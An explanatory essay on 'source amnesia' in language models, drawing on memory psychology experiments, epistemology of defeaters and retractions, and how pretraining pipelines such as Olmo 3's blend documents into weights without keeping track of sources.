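# Source amnesia in language models: knowing a fact without knowing where it came from

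## Facts, sources and the three questions that provenance answers

Source amnesia is remembering a fact without being able to say where, when or how one learned it. The term comes from the psychology of memory, and the condition is common. Most people can name the capital of Australia without being able to say who told them. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, show something similar. Developers train them on vast collections of text, and the trained model can reproduce many facts from those texts but usually cannot identify which documents a particular fact came from. The *source* of a claim is the document, author, outlet or person someone learned it from, and its *provenance* is the record of which sources it came from and by what route.

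Suppose Ruth reads in a magazine that the average household throws away 31 kilograms of bread a year. Two years later she remembers the figure but not whether it came from an article, a radio programme or her brother-in-law. Then she hears on the news that the magazine fabricated its figures for years. The news shocks her, but she does not connect it to the bread figure because she has forgotten where the figure came from, and the following week she repeats it to a dinner guest.

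Ruth has made no obvious mistake. She believes something about bread and has heard news about a magazine, but nothing in her memory connects the two. A language model whose training text included the article can be in the same position. When asked about bread waste, it answers 31 kilograms, but when asked where the figure comes from, it either replies that it cannot say or names a plausible source. If its training text also included reports of the scandal, it may answer questions about the magazine's disgrace quite accurately and still give the 31 kilograms.

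Provenance bears on three questions: whether the knower can name the source, whether the belief is still justified, and whether the knower can revise it if the source is discredited. The answer to one does not settle the others. Suppose Ruth's neighbour learned his own figure from a careful national survey and has also forgotten where he got it. He cannot name the source, yet his belief looks reasonable. Another reader might remember the magazine well and stubbornly keep believing the number. Revision does not strictly depend on Ruth's own memory, because if she kept the clipping, she can check it and correct herself. Similarly, a developer who keeps the training text has at least the raw material for tracing a fact to its source, even where the model cannot name one.

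### What people remember and what models store

Philosophers and psychologists commonly separate semantic memory from episodic memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* gives a simplified account in which semantic memory has propositions as its content and episodic memory represents events from the rememberer's own past. If you tell a friend about a strange thing you saw, she can later remember *that* it happened, but she can't remember the event itself because she didn't experience it. Ruth has kept a proposition about bread and lost her episodic memory of reading it. The distinction fits her case only loosely, because she could have kept "I read that in the magazine" as another proposition without remembering the reading, and it would have been just as useful to her when the news broke.

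Memory researchers distinguish *item memory*, knowing whether one has encountered something before, from *source memory*, knowing where, when and how one encountered it. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), a paper on how people misremember whether they made something with AI, uses this distinction. *Source monitoring* is the process of working out where a memory came from. According to the leading account, people do this by judging features of the memory itself, such as its perceptual detail and the feelings that go with it. Psychologists have studied the process extensively in the laboratory.

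A language model stores what it learns in its *weights*, the numbers that determine its output. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin 2026) gives a minimal working account of how training sets them. In *pretraining*, the model receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty over the whole *corpus*, the text on which developers train the model. The penalty for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9. If an article in the corpus gives a figure of 31 kilograms, a higher probability for "31" at that point means a lower penalty. Further training on sample answers and human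 ratings changes the same weights, which then stay fixed during conversations with users.

Lin distinguishes three places where a working system can hold information. The first is the weights, which he describes as a "lossy, biased compression of the training data". The second is the context, which consists of the conversation so far and any documents added to it. The third is storage outside the model, such as user profiles and databases, from which software copies text into the prompt. *Parametric knowledge* is what a model can state from its weights alone, with no document in the prompt and no search. Source amnesia is a problem of parametric knowledge. If someone pastes the bread article into the prompt, the model can easily point to it.

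Many chatbots now search the web and attach links to their answers, but this only partly solves the problem. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, points out that the sources a model learned from are not necessarily the ones it looks up. Suppose Ruth types "31 kilograms bread" into a search engine and finds a blog that gives the same number, which the blogger took from the magazine. Ruth now has a page to cite, but her belief has no more support than before, and she still doesn't know the real source. A model that searches for pages on a claim already in its weights can end up in the same position.

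A much coarser question than "which document?" is whether a model's answer came from the prompt or from its own knowledge. In the *Context or Knowledge* (2026) experiments, a model reads a one-sentence document that states a true fact, a false variant of it or something irrelevant. The model answers a question, then labels the answer's origin as "context" or "knowledge". Even a correct "knowledge" label does not narrow down which document in the corpus the fact came from.

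### What a model's "belief" is

Applied to a model, a *belief* is a claim that the model asserts and reasons from consistently. The word implies nothing about experience. A model that believes the bread figure answers 31 kilograms when asked directly and when the question is reworded. It also uses the figure in calculations, so when asked how much bread a town of 10,000 households throws away in a year, it answers about 310 tonnes.

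Consistency matters here because each answer is one sample from a range of possible answers. Lin distinguishes the probability distribution a model has learned from the samples a user happens to see. If a model gives the answer 31 once, then 12, 50 and 24 on later tries, it has no belief about bread that could be justified or revised.

The definition is deliberately minimal and applies to one claim at a time. Lin holds that present models lack "unified beliefs or intentions", and he would reserve such words for carefully specified functional roles. A claim-by-claim definition specifies a role of that kind. It does not require a model's claims to form one consistent view of the world, so it can cover a model that gives one figure in English and another in French.

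### Justification, and how it gets lost

*Defeaters in Epistemology*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, roughly defines a justified belief as one with a strong connection to truth, through evidence, grounds, or a way of forming beliefs that tends to indicate what is true. A justified belief can still be false. Ruth had no reason to distrust the magazine when she read the article, so on one natural view her belief was justified that day, regardless of the fabrication. It may never have been justified under process reliabilism, which ties justification to the reliability of the process that forms or keeps the belief. Much then depends on whether one describes that process as reading magazines, which is fairly reliable, or as reading that particular magazine, which was not.

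A *defeater* is, broadly, whatever takes away justification or knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes defeaters that are simply facts from defeaters in the believer's own mind. Before the scandal broke, the fabrication was a defeater of the first kind, because it would have removed Ruth's justification if she had believed it. It kept her from *knowing* the figure, even if the figure happened to be right, but it did not make her belief unreasonable. Once she heard the news, she had a defeater in her own mind as well.

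How the news affects her belief depends on which of two kinds of defeater it is, a distinction due to the philosopher John Pollock. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the claim false, while an *undercutting* defeater is only a reason to stop trusting the support for it. McGrath (2021), in *Undercutting Defeat*, illustrates both with a news story. You read on Buzzfeed that an official induced someone to commit perjury. If two major newspapers independently report that the official did no such thing, their reports rebut the story. If you learn instead that Buzzfeed's reporters relied on a single anonymous informant with a personal stake, that undercuts it. The official may still be guilty, but the Buzzfeed report no longer gives you much reason to think so.

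In simplified form, Pollock defines an undercutter as a reason to doubt or deny that your reason *P* would not be true unless your conclusion *Q* were true. For Ruth, *P* is "the magazine printed 31 kilograms" and *Q* is "households throw away 31 kilograms". The news that the magazine makes up its numbers is an undercutter, because such a magazine might well have printed 31 whatever the truth was. A study that weighed household rubbish and found 12 kilograms would be a rebuttal, which gives Ruth reason to believe that households throw away a different amount of bread. After an undercutter, she should go back to having no view unless she has other support for the number.

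All this assumes she knows that her number came from the magazine. Scott Sturgeon, whose account McGrath discusses, holds that thinking a source untrustworthy undercuts your belief if and only if you also believe that your belief rests on that source. His example is a milk taster who thinks she judges milk by taste but actually judges it by smell. Someone tells her, wrongly, that she is hallucinating a smell. Sturgeon holds that her verdict on the milk remains justified, because as far as she can tell smell has nothing to do with it. By the same reasoning, Ruth did nothing wrong at dinner.

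McGrath disagrees, in part. He argues that Sturgeon has described a separate kind of defeat, which targets what a person thinks her belief is based on, whereas real undercutting targets what it is actually based on. When someone infers a belief from other beliefs, McGrath holds, undercutting doesn't require any view about where the belief came from. He concedes that Pollock's account is in trouble for beliefs that weren't inferred from anything. Ruth's belief seems to be of this second kind. She may once have inferred the number from what the magazine said, but now she just seems to remember it. Philosophers call this the problem of *forgotten evidence*, in which someone keeps a belief after losing the reasons for it. One answer is *preservationism*, the view that a belief justified when formed stays justified for as long as memory retains it, unless it is defeated.

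A *retraction* is the formal withdrawal of a published work by its publisher. When the reason is fabricated data, the retraction is an undercutter, meaning that it removes support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. It changes only the publisher's own record, not copies, quotations, people's memories or the weights of any model trained before the notice appeared. If someone pastes the notice into a prompt, the model may answer differently in that conversation, but its weights stay the same, so other users' conversations are unaffected. Changing the weights takes further work, which involves *training-data attribution* (estimating which training documents produced or supported an output) and *unlearning* (changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain material).

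### The name "source amnesia" for language models

The comparison with amnesia started with anterograde amnesia, a different disorder from source amnesia. *Memento and Large Language Models* (Boaz, 2023) likened the models to the hero of the film *Memento*, who remembers his life up to a violent attack but can form no new memories after it. The comparison suits a system with frozen weights, but it has no bearing on whether the old memories come with their sources.

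Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik seem to have been the first to apply "source amnesia" to language models, in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (February 2024), though an earlier passing use may well exist. They object to the word "hallucination", which in people means perceiving something that is not there, and propose six terms from psychology instead, including suggestibility, confabulation and source amnesia. They describe source amnesia in a model as generating content without accurately recalling or acknowledging where the information came from. They call the language of cognitive dissonance, another of the six, strictly metaphorical and do not claim that models hold actual beliefs.

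Their evidence is one conversation. They asked LLaMA-2 7B, a small model from Meta, to describe detritivores (animals that feed on dead matter), and it gave a short description. When they asked for a citation, the model named a paper that does not exist and summarised it. *Confabulating Instead of Hallucinating in ChatGPT and Generative AI Errors* (2023), a post on a university website, defines amnesia as a loss of memory with no attempt to fill the gap, and confabulation as filling it. LLaMA-2 had no source to give and made one up, so the example mixes the two.

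The 2024 case study *ChatGPT as an Information Source for Patients with Migraines* reports two ways a chatbot can fail to give a real source. In eight of twenty rounds of questions about migraine, ChatGPT answered that it had no direct access to specific sources, which is close to plain source amnesia. In other rounds it gave references, most of which did not exist. The study is old for this field and describes a chatbot of its time, but the two failures are still worth distinguishing because an invented reference hides from the user that a source is missing, which the first kind of answer admits.

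Berberette and colleagues also imagine a model trained on medical literature and fiction that mixes the two in a medical answer. This model confuses *kinds* of source, but a model that always told novels from textbooks could still be unable to name a single textbook. As a remedy, Berberette and colleagues suggest improving models' ability to attribute what they state and adding algorithms that imitate human source monitoring. In April of the same year, *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) took up a similar goal, training a model to cite the pretraining documents from which it acquired its parametric knowledge. Its authors called this "intrinsic source citation" and believed they were the first to study it.

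## How people keep a fact and lose its source

Psychologists saw source amnesia in patients long before anyone named it. In 1911 Édouard Claparède read a story to a woman with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder. A few minutes later she could recall some of its details, but she denied that anyone had read her a story and said the details had come to her by chance. The term goes back to Evans and Thorn, who found in 1966 that hypnotised people could sometimes recall obscure facts without remembering that the experimenter had read them aloud.

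Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan (1984), in *Retrieval without Recollection*, collected cases like these and noticed a gap in the evidence. In the clinical cases, only one person could have been the source, so a patient who got the source wrong could only get it completely wrong. Studies of healthy people had the opposite fault. In one, students looked at photographs of faces in two rooms. Two days later they recognised 96% of the faces but picked the right room only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They had to choose one of the two rooms, so they could not answer that a face came from somewhere else.

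### Invented facts and two experimenters

Patients in the 1984 experiment could make both kinds of mistake. Eight people with severe memory disorders, caused by conditions including Alzheimer's disease, a head injury and encephalitis, sat one at a time at a table with a man at one end and a woman at the other. One of the two asked a question with an invented answer, such as what job Bob Hope's father had, and then told the patient the answer, "fireman". The question came up again after one or four others, at most a few minutes later. A patient who now said "fireman" had to explain how they knew. Since the answer was invented, the only possible source was one of the two people at the table.

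The experimenters mixed 32 invented facts with ten questions about things most people know, such as what Al Capone did, so "school" or "television" was sometimes a sensible source to name. The patients answered all ten correctly and gave sensible sources for them, so they understood what the experimenters were asking.

For comparison, 24 students heard 54 invented facts from two experimenters and took a test either twenty minutes or a week later. The week's delay was meant to lower the students' recall to the patients' level, and it did so almost exactly.

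| | Patients, after seconds or minutes | Students, after 20 minutes | Students, after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts recalled | 30% | 55% | 31% |
| Of the recalled facts: right experimenter | 37% | 85% | 58% |
| Wrong experimenter | 24% | 12% | 36% |
| Neither experimenter | 39% | 3% | 6% |

Schacter and colleagues call naming the wrong experimenter "source forgetting" and reserve "source amnesia" for the error in the last row, which is narrower than the term's ordinary sense. The students often forgot which of the two experimenters had told them a fact, but they almost always knew it was one of them. The patients recalled the same share of facts as the students, but they failed to place four in ten of those recalled facts in the experiment at all. A generally weak memory therefore doesn't explain the patients' errors, at least at this level of recall.

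The study is small, with only 76 facts recalled by all the patients combined, and the two groups followed different procedures. Schacter and colleagues also concede that healthy people might do as badly after months or years, and they ask whether readers remember who first told them that George Washington was the first president. Ruth, who read her bread figure two years ago, is closer to that case than to a student after a week.

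When patients recalled a fact but failed to attribute it to the experiment, they usually said they had guessed it or worked it out. In 30% of these cases they made up a source. One woman correctly recalled the invented fact that Henry Fonda was allergic to cats and said she had read it in a newspaper article. Students who failed to attribute a fact to the experiment after a week named a false source every time, but there were only 13 such cases. Later interviews suggested that some of these students wrote "television" when they meant "I'm guessing".

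### Frontal lobe damage and ageing

Some of the eight patients almost never forgot that a fact had come from the experimenters, while others forgot this for every fact they recalled. Schacter and colleagues ranked the patients on two tests that are sensitive to damage in the frontal lobes, the part of the brain behind the forehead. In one test, people sort cards by a rule that keeps changing, and in the other they list words that begin with a given letter. Patients who did worse on these tests had more source amnesia (a correlation of 0.74), but they did not recall significantly fewer facts. This is weak evidence, because there were only eight patients and the analysis was planned only afterwards. The researchers then tested four patients who had signs of frontal damage without a severe memory disorder. These four recalled only 17% of the facts, but they traced every one of them to the experimenters.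 Schacter and colleagues concluded that high rates of source amnesia require a severe memory disorder as well as frontal damage.

A University of Ottawa thesis, *Source amnesia in patients with frontal lobe damage*, complicates that conclusion. It compared people with damage confined to the frontal lobes with healthy people of similar age and education, again using invented facts, and tested them after fifteen minutes and after a week. The patients recalled as many facts as the healthy group but tended to make more errors about the source. Some with damage on the right side had trouble saying which presenter had told them a fact, while some with damage on the left had trouble saying where they had learned it at all. Those with left-side damage look like the group that Schacter and colleagues failed to find. The disagreement may be due to differences between the participants, since both samples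 were small or varied and the thesis reports tendencies in only some patients. The broader pattern is better supported. *Control the source*, a later study of patients with damage to the left frontal lobe, summarises the literature as linking frontal damage to poor source memory with little or no loss of memory for the items themselves.

Age is harder to study, because older people tend to forget more of everything, and a poor score on sources could simply be part of that. In *The Relation Between Source Memory and Aging*, Schacter, Kaszniak and colleagues (1991) showed participants a video in which a man and a woman read out 40 invented facts, then tested them after two minutes and after two hours. To separate source memory from general forgetting, they had some older participants watch extra times until they recalled as many facts as the young. In one version the two readers alternated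 unpredictably, and in the other each read the facts in long blocks. With fact recall equal, the older group was still worse at naming the reader in the block version, but not in the unpredictable one. Perhaps the young, but not the old, used the run of facts in one voice as an extra clue.

Ageing damages some kinds of source memory more than others. The review *Characterizing cognitive aging in humans with links to animal models* says that older adults lose more source memory than item memory, citing the meta-analysis *Differential Effects of Aging on Memory for Content and Context* (1995). That analysis found the largest age differences in memory for context that people were likely to have stored separately from the content. *Assumptions behind scoring source versus item memory* cautions that the result depends on whether the source is a location, a voice or a position in time. Older people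 also seem to remember more about the circumstances than they can report. *Context reinstatement effects in younger and older adults' memory* (2026), a meta-analysis of 33 studies with 2,177 participants, found that testing people in the context where they had learned something improved their memory by 0.32 standard deviations, and by the same amount in young and old.

Children make a related mistake. *Children's ability to edit their memories when learning about the environment* describes studies in which children went through several versions of the same event and later recalled many details but assigned them to the wrong occasion. A child might say she did the puzzle on the second visit when she did it on the third. She remembers the puzzle and the visits, but not which visit the puzzle belonged to.

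### Working out where a memory came from

According to the leading account, a memory typically has no tag that marks it as a dream, a newspaper story or something seen, and people infer the source each time they remember. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) is the main statement of this account. Marcia Johnson and Karen Mitchell later summarised it in an encyclopedia entry of the same name.

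People infer the source of a memory in roughly four steps. First, memory stores some of an event's features, such as objects, places, voices, emotions and the person's thoughts at the time, and binds them together more or less firmly. Later, some of these features come to mind. The person then compares them with what they expect memories from different sources to be like. Memories of things seen tend to have more visual and spatial detail, while memories of things imagined tend to have more traces of the effort of imagining. Finally, the person settles on a source, usually quickly and without noticing. If a mistake would have serious consequences, they may take longer and look for more evidence. For instance, you may vividly remember Frank talking to Paul at a party, but then recall that Frank was out of town that weekend.

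People also rely on plausibility when they finally decide where a fact came from. Someone who remembers reading about an alien invasion will probably decide it was in a tabloid, even if they don't remember the page. That guess is sensible, but it will be wrong if a serious magazine ran the story as a joke.

Even a person who reasons perfectly will make errors, because the features of different sources overlap. Suppose that 80% of the things you see leave a vivid picture, that 20% of the things you only imagine do too, and that you have equal numbers of each. If you judge every vivid memory to be real and every faint one to be imagined, you will be wrong one time in five, and no rule based on vividness alone does better. To improve on that, you would need some other feature, like Frank's trip.

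Many classic memory errors fit this account. People who hear "thread", "haystack" and "sharp" often remember hearing "needle", presumably because they thought of it while listening and later mistook the thought for a word they had heard. After the sentence "The man dropped the delicate glass pitcher on the floor", people often remember hearing that he *broke* it. Questions asked after an event can supply details that a witness later remembers as part of it. This matters a great deal in court. *Memory Source Monitoring and Eyewitness Testimony* (Lindsay, 1994) describes the witness's task as telling memories of the event apart from memories of other information about it.

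Johnson and Mitchell list conditions that make source errors more likely. People who are distracted or busy with their own feelings when a memory forms bind its source to its content only weakly. Time pressure, divided attention and low standards of evidence make errors more likely when they remember. Similar sources are harder to tell apart at both stages. The account also fits evidence from brain scans and patients, which suggests that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, binds the features of a memory together and that frontal regions help evaluate them. Damage to the hippocampus could therefore cause source errors by leaving a person with too little to judge from, and damage to the frontal regions could cause them by impairing the judgement.

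Ruth's bread figure is an extreme case of remembering too little to identify a source. She remembers "31 kilograms" but no page, voice or room connected with it. She can only guess the source from what the figure is about, and a statistic about household waste could plausibly come from almost anywhere.

### Remembering the correction and using the claim anyway

Ruth failed to revise her belief because she no longer knew that it came from the magazine. People can also fail to revise a belief when they know exactly where it came from and that the source was bad. A reminder of the source would help Ruth but not them. Psychologists have studied this second kind of failure mostly by telling people something, withdrawing it soon afterwards and measuring how much of the belief remains.

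In the best-known study, *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975), participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters told some that they had done very well and others that they had done badly, regardless of their real performance, then explained that the scores had been fixed in advance. The praised participants still rated their own ability higher than the criticised ones did. Observers who watched the whole procedure, including the explanation, made the same mistake about the participants. This effect is called *belief perseverance*.

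Loss of the source can't explain why the belief persists, since the feedback and its withdrawal came within one session. The usual explanation is that people quickly find reasons for what they have heard. A participant who believes she did well may think of her work with troubled teenagers, and she still has that reason after the score is withdrawn. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, tested this idea with invented case histories suggesting that risk-takers make either better or worse firefighters. Participants still believed in the connection after learning that the cases were fictitious, and believed in it more strongly if they had written an explanation for it.

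The effect depends a good deal on how thoroughly the false feedback is withdrawn. In the suicide-note study, a fuller debriefing that described belief perseverance itself generally removed the participants' false views of their own ability. McFarland, Cheam and Buehler (2007), in *The Perseverance Effect in the Debriefing Paradigm*, reproduced the original effect but found that telling participants the *test* was bogus, as well as the score, was enough to remove it. This suggests that some of the earlier participants may have been more reasonable than they seemed. If you learn only that your score was fake, you can still reasonably wonder how well you did on a test you believe is real, and your impression of having done well may seem to be evidence. The philosopher Gilbert Harman later used the debriefing studies to argue about whether people need to keep track of their reasons.

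In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had participants read a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. One report said that a closet had held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders, and a later one corrected this and said the closet had been empty. When participants then answered questions about the fire, such as what might have caused the explosions, many who could report the correction still used the paint and gas in their answers. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*.

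People relied on the paint and gas much less if the reports also mentioned evidence of arson, which gave them a replacement cause. One explanation is that a correction leaves the explosions without a cause, and people would rather keep a withdrawn cause than have none. This applies only to causal stories. Ruth's figure doesn't explain anything, so nobody needs a substitute for it to understand something else.

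Estimates of the size of the effect vary widely. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) analysed 52 samples with 6,878 participants and found that corrections had a large effect, but that the misinformation still had a large effect after correction, between 0.75 and 1.06 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) covered 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of only −0.05, where zero would mean that the correction had completely undone the damage. On the same scale, the figures from *Debunking* are correlations of about 0.35 to 0.47. The two analyses selected different studies, which probably accounts for much of the gap, and neither number is reliable as a single estimate of the effect's size. Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked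 less well when people had heard the claim several times or from a credible source, and better when the original source made the correction.

Some people who keep using a corrected claim may not believe the correction. O'Rear and Radvansky (2020), in *Failure to Accept Retractions*, found that this was true of a good share of their participants and accounted for much of the claim's continued influence. Someone who reads that a closet was full and then that it was empty has two reports and no obvious reason to prefer the second. If she believes the first, her judgment is open to dispute, but she has not forgotten to update her belief.

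### When the doubt fades before the message

The *sleeper effect* occurs when a message that people at first discounted becomes more persuasive over time. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield named it in 1949, after finding that some effects of a wartime film on American soldiers' opinions were stronger after nine weeks than after five days. They suspected that the soldiers had forgotten where the message came from.

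In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) had students read the same articles under different bylines. An article on whether atomic submarines were feasible, for example, was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper. Immediately afterwards, the net share of opinions that moved towards the article was about 23% for trusted sources and 7% for distrusted ones. Four weeks later the gap had gone, because articles from trusted sources had lost influence and those from distrusted sources had gained some.

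Hovland and Weiss thought the students still remembered the sources but no longer connected them with the content unless prompted. Kelman and Hovland (1953) tested this with a talk in favour of treating young offenders leniently, which students heard from a speaker they trusted or from one they did not. Three weeks later, the experimenters reminded half the students who the speaker had been. Among these students, the difference between the two speakers' influence came back, as this explanation predicted.

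Later researchers struggled to reproduce the sleeper effect, in which a message from a distrusted source becomes more persuasive over time. The gap between trusted and distrusted sources can also close because the trusted message fades, which is not evidence that the discounted message gained. Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, ran the same design seven times and did not find a reliable rise. Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues (1988) later produced the effect consistently in a long series of experiments, reported under the subtitle *The Sleeper Effect Is Dead. Long Live the Sleeper Effect*. For the effect to appear, participants had to pay attention to the arguments, receive the discrediting information after the message, and rate the communicator's trustworthiness immediately.

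Their explanation is that the message and the doubt both fade, but the doubt fades faster. Suppose an article pushes your opinion up by 10 points and the news that its author is a fraud pushes it down by 8, so you end up 2 points above where you started. If the effect of the article halves every six weeks and that of the news every two, then after six weeks the article still adds 5 points and the news takes away only 1. You are now 4 points above where you started, although you have learned nothing new. When the warning comes first, people probably resist the arguments as they read them, which leaves a much smaller effect to emerge later.

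Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) also found, in their meta-analysis *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, that a message people had reason to doubt can become more persuasive over time. The rise was stronger when both the arguments and the reason for doubt made a strong impression at the start, when the doubt came second, and when people were able and motivated to think about the message. Careful readers are therefore still susceptible, since they remember the arguments best.

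## How training on a corpus separates facts from their sources

People usually store something about a source and later lose access to it. For language models, much of the loss happens before training starts, while developers prepare the text. Commercial developers publish little about this work, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, has released its Olmo 3 models with the data and code that produced them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps in detail.

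### From web page to token sequence

About three quarters of the corpus comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents from it, collected up to the end of 2024. Their software extracted the readable text from the web formatting. Filtering out spam, adult sites, repetitive pages and languages other than English left about 39 billion documents, and deleting exact copies left 12.8 billion.

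The team then looked for near-identical documents, such as one article on several sites with different headers and footers, and kept only the most recently crawled copy. Suppose an aggregator site reposted the magazine's bread article and was crawled a month after the magazine. The corpus would then contain only the aggregator's copy, so even a perfect record of the corpus would give the wrong site. A further pass deleted repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, leaving at least one occurrence of each, and removed 14% of the text. Much of what it targeted was headers and footers, where many sites print their names.

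The team processed academic PDFs in a similar way and also removed web addresses from their text. The released files keep each web page's address and crawl date, but in fields separate from the text the model trains on.

Developers commonly join documents end to end and cut the combined text into fixed-length sequences. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) used sequences of 512 tokens for its experiments on how much a model can store, and Olmo 3 used 8,192. Long documents are split across sequences, and the Olmo collection has 22.3 million PDFs of more than about 8,000 tokens. If a cut falls between a paper's title page and its main result, the model processes the result with no sign of who reported it.

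Some training text has no human author. Olmo 3's second training stage includes 101 million synthetic question-and-answer items made from Reddit and another 16 million made from Wikipedia. If the model learns a fact from one of these items, the immediate source is the generated item, and the Reddit post or Wikipedia article behind it is one step further back.

### One set of weights for every document

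In each training step, the model processes a batch of sequences, and the training program computes the penalty, −log *p* for every token, and adjusts the weights to make it smaller. In its simplest form the adjustment is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η(t) · (1/n) · [∇ℓ(x₁, θ(t)) + … + ∇ℓ(xₙ, θ(t))]

Here θ(t) is the list of all the weights after *t* steps, about 7 billion numbers for the smaller Olmo 3 model. The batch contains *n* sequences, x₁ to xₙ, and ℓ is the average penalty over the tokens of one sequence. The gradient, ∇ℓ, gives the rate at which the penalty rises as each weight increases, so subtracting it moves every weight in the direction that lowers the penalty. The learning rate η(t) sets the size of the step. For Olmo 3 7B, it rose to 0.0003 early in training and then fell gradually to a tenth of that.

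Each training step for this model used about 4 million tokens, and the first stage of training took about 1.4 million steps. The average document had around 1,500 tokens, so a typical batch contained some 2,700 documents. The program averages the gradients from the whole batch before it changes any weight, so a page about bread and a page about motorcycles in the same batch alter the same 7 billion weights in a single update. Nothing in the new weights marks which page contributed what.

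Adding up all the steps gives

θ(T) = θ(0) − [η(0)·g(0) + η(1)·g(1) + … + η(T−1)·g(T−1)]

where *T* is the number of steps, θ(0) is the random starting point and g(t) is the average gradient at step *t*. The trained weights are a starting point minus a very long sum, and a sum doesn't reveal its parts. If you know only that two numbers add up to 12, they could be 5 and 7 or 4 and 8. Someone who has kept the corpus, the order of the batches and copies of the weights from along the way can recompute some of the parts. The final weights alone are not enough.

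The parts also depend on one another, because each gradient is computed using the weights as they stand at that step. An article seen at step 1,000 changes the weights differently from the same article at step 1,000,000, when the model has already learned most of its content from other documents. In practice, developers use more elaborate rules than the one above. Allen-Zhu and Li used a common one, AdamW, which combines each new gradient with a running average of earlier ones and so mixes documents across steps as well as within them.

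### When a source helps to predict the text

The training loss depends only on the tokens in the sequence. If a document's web address is stored in a separate field, training can't connect the document's facts to it, however large the model is.

A model can learn a claim's source when the text names it. If an article reads "according to the World Bank", the model has to predict the words "World Bank", and it can then use them to predict what follows. When thousands of documents put the same name next to the same claim, linking the two lowers the training loss each time. This is presumably why a chatbot can tell you that "I think, therefore I am" comes from Descartes. It has learned the attribution as another fact about the sentence, most likely from textbooks and web pages that quote him. It names the source that writers credit, which need not be the document it learned from. If a hundred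 blogs wrote that households throw away 31 kilograms of bread "according to the magazine", a model could name the magazine correctly even if the article never entered the corpus.

The model trains on any byline that survives the cleaning, but an unfamiliar journalist's name does little to help it predict the rest of her article. If the model already gives "31" a probability of 0.9 at the right place in the sentence, the penalty there is 0.11 whether or not the weights link the figure to the journalist, so training does little to create the link.

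This changes when sources disagree. Suppose half the documents about bread waste say 31 kilograms and half say 12. If nothing distinguishes the two groups, the best the model can do is give each figure a probability of 0.5, for a penalty of 0.69 every time. If one figure comes from magazines and the other from scientific reports, a model that picks up the difference in style can bring the penalty close to zero. On this reasoning, training preserves some information about sources where they conflict and very little where a claim has gone unchallenged, as Ruth's figure had until the scandal.

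The information a language model retains about a fact's source is mostly about the kind of source. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Tim Cook, the Apple executive, who appears online both in biographies and in memes such as "Tim doesn't cook anymore". Recognizing whether a page is a biography or a meme helps a model predict its text much more than recognizing which of ten thousand biography pages it is. The wording is usually enough to tell a biography from a meme.

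### Facts with thousands of sources and facts with one

Allen-Zhu and Li think it plausible that one pass through Wikipedia exposes a model to the capital of the United States a thousand times, and one pass through Common Crawl a million times. The model doesn't learn the fact from any single document, and it would still give the right answer if a developer deleted any one of them before training.

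How much each document contributes to a learned fact depends on the order in which the documents arrive. Take a toy model with one weight *z*, which sets the probability of "31" in the bread sentence by the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The gradient of −log *p* with respect to *z* is −(1 − *p*), so with a learning rate of 1, each document that contains the figure raises *z* by 1 − *p*. If *p* starts at 0.50, the first document raises it to 0.62, the second to 0.71 and the third to 0.76, so the first raises *p* by about twice as much as the third. If the three documents are identical, reordering them leaves the final weight the same but changes how much each one contributed. In a corpus with a million such documents, nearly all of them arrive when *p* is already close to 1, so they barely change the weight.

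A fact that appears in only one document has a single source, and the model would presumably lack the fact without that document. Such facts would be the easiest to trace, but they are also the ones a model is least likely to know. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies and counted how many times each fact came up, usually in different words. The models stored the most per weight when each fact came up about 1,000 times, and half as much when it came up 100 times. These were small models and artificial texts, and a large model may well pick up a striking fact from far fewer mentions.

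Ruth's figure could easily belong to both groups. Deduplication removes near-identical copies of the magazine article, but it leaves the blog posts and newspaper columns that repeat the figure in different wording. The model may have learned "31 kilograms" from several hundred documents that all depend on one fabricated article. Removing that article from the corpus would hardly change what the model learns.

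### The weights and the text in numbers

A rough calculation for Olmo 3 7B shows how little room the weights have compared with the text. Ettinger and colleagues trained the model in a number format that uses 16 bits per weight, so 7 billion weights take up about 112 billion bits, or 14 gigabytes. The first stage of training used 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents. Dividing the bits among them gives

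- 112 billion ÷ 5.93 trillion ≈ 0.019 bits per token
- 112 billion ÷ 3.87 billion ≈ 29 bits per document

A letter in ordinary computer text takes 8 bits, so each document's share would be slightly too small to store a four-letter word. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 7B* lists the two later stages at 100 billion and 50 billion tokens, and including them lowers the first figure by only about 2.5%. Anyone can inspect most of the text, since Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool* contains the web pages and PDFs from which the team drew the first-stage mixture.

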